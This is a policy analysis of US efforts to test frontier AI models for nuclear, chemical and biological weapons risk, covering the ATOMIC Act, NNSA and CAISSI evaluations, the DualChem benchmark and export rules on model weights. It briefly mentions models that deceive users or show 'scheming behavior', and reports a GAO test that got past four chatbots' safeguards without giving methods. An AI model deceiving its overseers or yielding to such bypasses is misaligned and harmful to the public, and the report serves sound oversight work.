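Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA is voluntary. On July 27, 2026, Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, joined by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to establish such testing by law. The stated purpose of H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, is to direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program".

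The Energy Department's national laboratories would run the tests, according to the sponsors' announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI* (2026). They would look for models that generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their guardrails, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. The program would also develop containment plans, mitigation strategies and technical standards. The announcement does not name specific laboratories, but the NNSA's weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

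The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", as Deseret News (2026) reports it, covers five things:

- technical help likely to serve the unlawful development, acquisition or use of a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- the generation of Restricted Data;
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- unauthorized access to, or interference with, such a system by a foreign terrorist organization or adversary;
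- "scheming behavior" (deception by a model in pursuit of its own ends) that relates to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

Only the first two directly concern the information a model gives a would-be weapons builder. The item on Restricted Data may also be too broad, because some information has circulated publicly for years without the government declassifying it. A model could cause an "incident" by repeating it without giving anyone new help.

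Sources differ on who must take part. According to the sponsors' announcement, the bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that developers can also qualify by using an enormous amount of computing power in training, and that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations "per second". "Per second" appears to be a mistake, since such thresholds normally count the total operations in training. The newspaper expects OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta to qualify.

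These companies would have to provide secure access and technical information, as KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* also reports. However, neither the announcement nor the press accounts mention a penalty for refusing or a power to block the release of a model that does badly. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News that the bill was about research and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. U.S. Congress' *S. 2938* (2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September, is much stricter. It would also set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department, but would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki.

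Congress would receive the first report under the ATOMIC Act within a year. The report would cover trends, capabilities and risks, and recommend whether Congress should legislate further. Annual updates would follow for the rest of the program's seven years. The bill would protect the companies' trade secrets, and its sponsors do not promise a public version of the reports. The official record shows only that the bill was introduced in the House, and no committee appears to have voted on it as of early October 2026.

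The bill would miss capable models from smaller or foreign companies. Caprio answered that many of these developers train on the outputs of the large American models, so testing the large ones would in effect test the rest. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. His argument is only partly convincing. A model trained on another's outputs may acquire much of its knowledge but lack its safeguards, and the developer can add further training, so a good result for Claude would be weak evidence of how a model trained on its outputs behaves.

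### How far material limits the danger

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, he wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium more strictly. If a student could produce a design, secrecy about designs was a weak defense and control of the material mattered more.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. In 2025 the forum held workshops on civilian nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts considered the most serious outcomes to be theft of material that could be used in a weapon and sabotage that releases a great deal of radiation. Both require an attacker to get into a guarded facility. Operators protect these facilities with several independent layers of physical and computer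 security, with the strictest measures for the most sensitive material. A chatbot's explanation of nuclear physics doesn't get an attacker through those layers. The forum concludes that access to material is the main bottleneck, and that testing the defenses of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing models.

It does describe some ways AI could weaken the defenses. A model could compile public information about a site, which people once had to request and piece together by hand. It could also help plan an attack or write convincing messages to deceive staff. These are general skills that would also help in attacks on other infrastructure, so a classifier trained to spot questions about weapons development might miss requests for such help.

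The argument about material is strong for terrorists and criminals, who would have to steal it or buy it from a thief. It also agrees with the Vienna center's earlier finding that AI cannot supply uranium or plutonium, although the two projects are not fully independent because the center took part in both. But the forum left weapons design out of the workshops because the subject requires classified knowledge, so it could not have found out whether models help with design. Its two main scenarios also did not cover radiological weapons, for which an attacker could use material from medicine or industry. Amazon's planning study found material uplift only for these weapons.

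A government that wants the bomb is in a different position because it can produce its own nuclear material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could help such a state design weapons and the plants that make the material, and could guide less experienced staff through work that used to require experts. Combined with 3D printing, it could help a program make parts that it would otherwise have to buy abroad, where export controls might stop the purchase or reveal it. The final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, so inspectors and intelligence agencies mainly watch for the production of material, which needs large plants. If a state could build those plants with fewer foreign purchases and fewer specialists, they would have less evidence to find.

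Allison and Herzog express this contest as an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is the ability of states to build weapons undetected and D is the ability of others to detect them. They set the starting values at 20 and 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection ahead. If D stayed constant, P would have to reach two and a half times its starting value for the index to reach zero. They assume that P grows quickly and smoothly because companies improve AI for commercial reasons, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. The units are abstract and the growth rates are assumptions, so the model cannot predict when detection might fall behind. Allison and Herzog present it as a way to organize the problem. They also cite Montgomery, a skeptic who expects states to have trouble fitting new technologies into nuclear programs, but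 respond that AI is already in general commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it.

The best public evidence that AI helps skilled weapons engineers comes from the NNSA. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an article by the agency's administrator in War on the Rocks, describes how laboratory engineers used a commercial frontier model to design Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a warhead would meet in flight. The engineers and the model refined thousands of initial options using supercomputer simulations, and a 3D printer made the body. The administrator claims the method reduces the need for scarce engineering talent. Aires Tide is not a weapon, and its designers could draw on decades of expertise and some of the world's most powerful computers. The project is weak evidence about novices, but it supports Allison and Herzog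 on states that already have engineers. A test of nuclear uplift should therefore include trained teams as well as amateurs.

### A weapons agency as the judge

The strongest reason to give the task to the NNSA is that its laboratories have computers cleared for the secrets involved and staff who can recognize a correct weapons design. The Frontier Model Forum found that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to design tests or decide what level of ability should count as dangerous. The classifier also shows that the agency can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use.

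But the NNSA is also a customer of AI companies. A 2025 law gave $115 million to speed up nuclear security missions through AI, according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. An agency that relies on a company's model to modernize the stockpile has a reason to avoid conflict with that company. Its officials may still judge the model fairly, but outsiders cannot check when the results are secret. For example, the administrator's article assures readers that an ordinary person cannot get a useful weapon design out of AI, and points to specially configured guardrails and isolated government computers. Those measures protect the government's copy, but the NNSA's unpublished tests were meant to determine whether the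 public versions of such models could help someone design a weapon.

The agency's expertise also does not cover every test the ATOMIC Act lists. Weapons designers have no special skill in testing whether a model deceives its users, which is closer to the work of the government's general evaluation center. Funding rules could also limit the agency's testing. The defense law for fiscal 2026 restricts the NNSA's AI research funds to nuclear security missions and makes outside programs pay the full cost of using its resources, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. Tests for nuclear misuse probably count as nuclear security work, but broader tests may not.

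Closer ties between the laboratories and AI companies also carry a security risk. CSIS, a Washington research institute, warns that such partnerships give spies more places to break in, since a partner with weak security may hold valuable data. Unreleased model weights are also a target, and a testing program would bring more of them into contact with the laboratories.

On balance, the NNSA should judge nuclear design risk, because no other civilian body can tell whether a model's answers are correct, but it should not be the only one to review its findings. Cleared reviewers from outside the weapons program could examine the full results. The agency could also publish which model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, the level of skill the testers assumed, and a broad rating of how much the model helped. Officials would need to check what even a broad rating reveals, but publishing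 it would be far less risky than publishing the graded answers. The ATOMIC Act's reports to Congress would allow some outside scrutiny, though the sponsors have not described any independent review of the tests themselves.

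## The US government's evaluation center for AI models

The NNSA can grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons, but chemistry and biology need different specialists. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests commercial models in those fields for the US government. It is a small civilian office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISSI can test open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, without permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release.

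The Biden administration created the office as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The office got its third name in autumn 2026. President Trump had signed an order in late September telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For the time being, the order defined the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, so the renaming did not change what the office tests.

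Lutnick also made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* restates this role under the new name. CAISSI therefore has to keep companies willing to cooperate even though, as an evaluator, it sometimes has to tell them that a product is dangerous. It has no legal power to use if a company stops cooperating.

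### How the agreements work

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign such an agreement. By September 2025, the center had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, including their chemical and biological capabilities, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

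Under these agreements, a developer lets the center's staff test a model before its public release. The staff may also test it after release, when customers have started to use it in ways nobody planned. They share their findings with the developer, who decides whether to change anything. OpenAI says this kind of work has strengthened the safeguards in its products. That is some evidence that developers act on the results, though OpenAI is describing its own conduct.

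NIST says developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, though it gives no proportion. These versions keep refusals from hiding a model's capabilities, so testing them measures what would be available to someone who jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. Evaluators need a second test, with the safeguards on, to find out how well those safeguards work.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information. The center's own staff know more about AI than about weapons, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. The taskforce regularly gives feedback, and evaluators from across the government can join tests, so the center can draw on specialists such as toxicologists and weapons designers without employing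 them.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not released. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes all of these as published, but NIST said only that the center had completed them. The total is weak evidence about CBRN because it does not show how many evaluations covered weapons, how many used models without safeguards, or how often a developer delayed or changed a model afterwards.

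The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the May agreements and called the center the "right institutional home" for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Because the agreements are voluntary, this praise does not show how its members would respond to an evaluator that could block a release.

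### DualChem and what its scores measure

In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. The partners had announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The benchmark has 600 questions on areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale contrasts DualChem with earlier benchmarks built on openly harmful requests. A working chemist might ask DualChem's questions, and the answers could serve a lawful or a harmful purpose.

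Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were right about 50% of the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how serious each question was differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

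Most people who ask dual-use questions are students or chemists, so answering one is not a fault in itself. But it is worrying that the models' answers did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Training models to recognize danger better would not solve this problem, because recognizing danger did not change what they did. Other tests have also found weak refusals in chemistry. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), two models refused only about a third of the questions in a set designed to measure safe behavior.

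Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem's accuracy scores cannot measure that, because only models take the test. If novices with a search engine could answer 60% of the questions, a model that scores 67% would add little, but if they could answer only 10%, it might add a great deal.

FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond what a person already knows. That baseline is too low for policy, because an ordinary chemistry textbook would also provide uplift.

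Some chemistry benchmarks have a human score for comparison. Experts scored 43.3% on WMDP-Chemistry, a set of questions meant as a proxy for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, and all the frontier models in the 2025 technical report did significantly better. This shows that the models know a lot of chemistry, but measuring uplift would require a comparison with novices who have ordinary resources. Participants in the biology laboratory trial had leading models and still mostly failed, which is a reason not to skip that comparison.

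An average score also doesn't show how much a model would help with a whole task, which depends on how errors compound and whether the user can spot them. In a five-step task where one wrong answer ruins the result, errors are independent and the user cannot spot them, a model that is right 67% of the time would get all five steps right in 13.5% of attempts (0.67⁵), and a model that is right half the time would do so in 3.1% (0.5⁵). A 17-point gap on single questions becomes a fourfold difference on the whole task. A trained chemist, however, might notice the wrong answers and ask again, and so get good results from either model.

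A benchmark's usefulness also depends on how difficult its questions are. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the same results. The study found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. DualChem's top score of 67% leaves room to measure further progress, but officials would learn more from the results on its hardest questions than from the average.

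Scale withholds the questions so that developers cannot train models on them. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, argued that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they score well without gaining the general ability the tests are supposed to measure. Withholding the questions is the right choice for a government test, although outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are difficult or dangerous.

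DualChem is most useful as a screening tool. CAISSI could run it on every new model and reserve slower, more expensive trials with people for models whose scores jump. Fenkell left the analysis and the policy decisions to the government, so a high score has no automatic consequence.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, four months before DualChem appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a separate process for testing frontier models that covers only hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the process. The NSA is the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The three agencies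 must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISSI.

The process has four parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
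2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the agencies find. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August.

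The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In practice, this gap may be smaller for general-purpose models, because they tend to improve at many things at once. A model that is excellent at biology will often be good enough at hacking for the order to cover it, and the agencies would then have access to it. The order neither forbids nor requires them to test it for CBRN risks, and the terms of access may restrict what they do with it.

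Biological design tools are a clearer omission. A program that proposes new proteins cannot break into a computer network, so it would never meet a threshold based on hacking, however useful it might be to a weapons program.

The timetable also suits cyber tests better than biology tests. Agencies can run thousands of simulated cyberattacks within the 30-day access period, but the biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. A similar trial would not fit even if evaluators had recruited all the participants in advance.

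This leaves CBRN assessment to CAISI's voluntary agreements, which cover chemistry and biology, and the NNSA's voluntary work on nuclear weapons. Neither covers radiological weapons, even though Amazon's planning study found uplift there. The NNSA would be the natural assessor, since it already works to keep radioactive material from people who would misuse it. Developers that have signed no agreement can release a model without any federal testing.

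A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, might address some of this. The group, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, and its responsibilities include biosecurity, according to TechRadar. Its charter allows an extension or the transfer of its work to another body.

### Money, leadership and publication

CAISSI was poorly equipped to fill the gap. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that the center's connection to the White House had grown closer, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

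The center's leadership troubles began in April, when the researcher Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer, though he offered no proof of this (Khanna, 2026). Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce Department spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the center's acting director as well. The center had three leaders in about four months, while it was negotiating with some of the world's richest companies.

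CAISI's budget is small even compared with the cost of the research it would need. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, and METR recommends about two such trials a year. Two would take 38% of the budget and cover only one of the four types of weapon.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year. Two biology trials would cost less than 5% of that. The AP calls the American center "tiny" and reports departures, but it gives no staff numbers for either body, so the budgets are the better guide to the difference in capacity.

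The two are more alike in their formal independence. Like the American center, the British institute is part of a government department and has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, with which it has tested safeguards against biological misuse. Neither is independent of its government in the way a court or central bank is. British ministers may have less reason to play down a bad result because they have fewer leading AI companies to protect, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But they also have less influence over American developers. The British institute's clearest advantage is therefore its funding.

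Critics of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change if the center doesn't publish its evaluations.

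The Standing, a minor outlet, reported that administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center in June to stop publishing evaluations until the government had put Executive Order 14409 into effect. A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supports this account. On June 30 he asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd (2026) argued that good research from the center makes American developers more competitive, and asked for publication "to the extent possible".

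Khanna made a narrower complaint in August, that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Some publication has continued. NIST has issued guidance under the center's new name on how to respond to incidents during training and testing, and Scale was free to announce the DualChem results. The most important loss for nonproliferation is of published evaluations of particular models. Officials have good reason to withhold some of those results, because a detailed ranking would show would-be attackers which model to use, but they can edit the reports and still disclose whether a test took place.

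Some members of Congress have tried to enlarge the center. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They had not introduced the bill when Transformer published the article, and many Democrats objected to a provision that would override state laws. In June lawmakers tried to add funding for the center to a separate bill, but a procedural rule blocked the amendments. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

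In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, released the results of a covert test in which investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help someone plan a conventional attack, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The auditors withheld their methods, ran too few trials to compare the companies, and did not measure whether the chatbots were more useful than an ordinary web search, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) also noted. The test is evidence that safeguards can fail, but it does not show whether the models have CBRN capabilities or provide uplift.

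### Choosing an assessor

Four kinds of institution could test models for the US government or check its tests. They differ in what they know, what developers let them see, and who can put pressure on them.

| Assessor | Expertise | Access to models | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | AI testing; borrows weapons experts from other agencies | By agreement, before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; open-weight models need no agreement | Can test in classified settings; published less in 2026 | No regulatory power; reports informally to the White House |
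| NSA | Hacking and computer security | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Classified benchmark | Sets the standard and judges by it |
| Federally funded research centers | Varies; some specialize in cybersecurity, others in nuclear weapons | Would need the government or a developer to arrange it | Secure sites and cleared staff | No fees from developers; depend on a sponsoring agency |
| Private evaluators | AI testing; weapons knowledge varies | Each developer decides | Usually no access to government secrets | Developers can limit or end their work |

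The NSA has strengths in its own field, and AI companies cooperate with intelligence agencies. Anthropic, for example, worked with them on tests in which its Mythos model found weaknesses in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. But neither those strengths nor this cooperation qualifies the NSA to judge chemistry or biology. Under the order, the NSA's director also both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, a flaw Mingyan (Iris) Liu identified in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This would be a problem in any field, because nobody outside the process with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

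Liu proposes adding federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term agreements with a government agency. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers it manageable because the centers already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

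Her argument is convincing on independence from companies but less so on independence from the government, because a center that relies on the Pentagon for its income may hesitate to embarrass it. The centers she names were also chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so CBRN testing would need others. The NNSA's weapons laboratories are federally funded centers, which shows that this kind of organization can handle weapons secrets. Chemical and biological testing would need centers with laboratories and experience running trials with people.

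Private evaluators can often hire AI specialists more easily than a government office can, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted their work. But AI companies can limit these evaluators' access or drop their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, asked the news agency what role government testing plays if companies are setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside firms. For CBRN, its role is fairly clear, because the government has classified knowledge of weapons and of the people trying to get them, and does not depend on developers for business.

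All four would face a technical problem in testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act in the real world. Checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. In a weapons test, an agent might fail to finish the task but still solve the step that usually stops novices, so evaluators would need a record of everything it did.

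On present evidence, CAISI is the best choice to lead testing in chemistry and biology. It already has agreements with the main developers, and through TRAINS it can consult weapons experts whom a private firm could not. It is vulnerable to political pressure, and more money alone would not fix that. The center could set its criteria before each test, and a federally funded research center could repeat a sample of the tests each year. If the research center sent its results to Congress as well as to the Commerce Department, an official would find it much harder to soften a finding unnoticed.

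## The 2025 US rule on exporting model weights

CAISSI and the NNSA can test a model, but neither can stop a company from sending it abroad. Export law can, and in January 2025 the US government used it for the first time to restrict model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. It added the weights of certain advanced closed models to controls that already covered advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. The rule is still worth studying because BIS had to describe a dangerous model in the terms of a control list, and it did so by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

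### The list entry

BIS gave weights their own entry, numbered 4E091, on the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (additions and multiplications). A company needed a license to send these weights to any other country. An exception allowed it to send them without a license, under security conditions, to companies headquartered in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Germany and Japan. BIS would normally have refused a license for any other recipient.

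The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. US export law generally does not restrict published information, and BIS treated published weights the same way. A developer could therefore have avoided the license requirement by giving the weights to everyone, including buyers whom BIS would have refused. The exemption made some sense in January 2025 because the best closed models were ahead of the best open ones and BIS wanted to protect that lead. But the rule was a weak nonproliferation measure, since a terrorist group or a weapons program can download an open model as easily as a university can.

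The entry also did not cover people who used a model through its developer's service, so a foreign laboratory that could not obtain the weights could still query the model.

### Withdrawal and repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, so the wording mattered. The web version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

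Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the matter, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In its May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the blanket policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. So for 18 months, a company that sent covered weights abroad without a required license would have broken a regulation that the government had promised not to enforce.

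BIS nearly acted sooner, sending a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but it withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came eight months later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It deleted entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. It also deleted a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

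Nothing has replaced the entry for weights. The new rule restricts chips instead. A company needs a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies also need a license to export the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain approved companies are exempt.

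BIS justifies these limits partly on the grounds that foreign companies could use the computing power to train models that help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction". But the license requirement depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered, so officials can apply it without testing any model for weapons knowledge.

The new rule may also be open to challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It then supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the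 rule.

### What the compute threshold measured

A common estimate of the computing operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use.

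Take two invented models, each with 1 trillion parameters. The developer trains the first on 15 trillion tokens and the second on 18 trillion:

- first model: 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the line;
- second model: 6 × 10¹² × 18 × 10¹² = 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, just above it.

Under the Diffusion Rule, the developer would have needed a license to export the second model's weights but not the first's. The second had 20% more training text, which would probably make it slightly better overall. Neither total depends on what the text was about. If the developer had removed advanced virology from the second model's training data but not from the first's, the first model could have been more dangerous, even though exporting its weights required no license.

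The rule uses total training compute in place of an assessment because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable in general. Compute is a reasonable basis for guessing which models deserve attention, but it is a poor estimate of uplift. The trial of novices in biology showed that even a direct measure of a model's knowledge predicts poorly what its users can do in a laboratory, and training compute is a less direct measure.

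The relationship between compute and ability also changes as developers find better training methods. Suppose that an ability first appears in a model trained with C₀ operations, and that better methods halve the compute needed for it every h months. After t months a developer needs only

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability starts at C₀ operations and halves every h months, it falls to a fixed threshold L after h × log₂(C₀/L) months. For a first model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the rule's threshold, this takes about 19 months if the requirement halves every year, 13 months if it halves every eight months, and 38 months if it halves every two years. The first developer would have needed a license to export the model's weights, but a later developer who trained an equally capable model with less computation than the threshold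 would not.

Developers have other ways to make a model more capable with little training compute. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or run a finished model for longer on each question. BIS could have lowered the threshold from time to time to keep up, but that would also have covered many ordinary models with no special knowledge of weapons.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was too high for biology from the start. Specialized biological design tools train on much less data than chatbots, so few if any would have come near it. The US government knew this, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ for general models but one a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Diffusion Rule's entry for weights kept only the higher threshold.

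Still, a compute threshold has practical advantages over testing models for weapons capabilities. A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it knows months in advance whether it will need a license. Officials can also check the reported total against the developer's hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. A developer that had used such a cluster but reported a much smaller total would have to explain why it bought so many chips and used so much electricity. The calculation requires no secret knowledge of weapons, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses to answer questions.

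People would still dispute, for instance, whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training text, but officials can settle such questions in a definition. Defining "meaningful" uplift is much harder. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which models to test first. The EU's AI Act uses a compute figure as a presumption that a developer can contest, while the Diffusion Rule treated its figure as decisive.

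The 2026 chip rule shows how much the effect of such a threshold depends on its level. Its limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 of the chips in the example above, if they use 16-bit numbers. Running at 40% of full speed, they would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice the 2026 limit without a license as a low-volume order. With the 2026 rule, BIS dropped its control on finished models but extended its older chip controls to fairly modest amounts of rented computing power. The low limit makes large training runs harder but does not rule them out, because a Chinese company could still combine rented capacity with its own chips.

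### Answers as controlled technology

Although entry 4E091 is gone, older export regulations still cover some of the information users get from a model. The most important are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by BIS, which cover dual-use technology, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, which cover technical data about military items.

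Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both can apply to a chatbot's answer. Both define controlled information as what someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a drawing of a missile part needs a license when an engineer emails it abroad, an equally good drawing from a chatbot should need one too.

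The article reports tests that support this. The Law Reform Institute, working with a former analyst of munitions classifications, asked models from four leading US developers plain questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were right, and the institute has not disclosed the categories. The tests therefore do not show how often models produce such information or whether they do so for CBRN weapons, but they are evidence that the question is more than theoretical.

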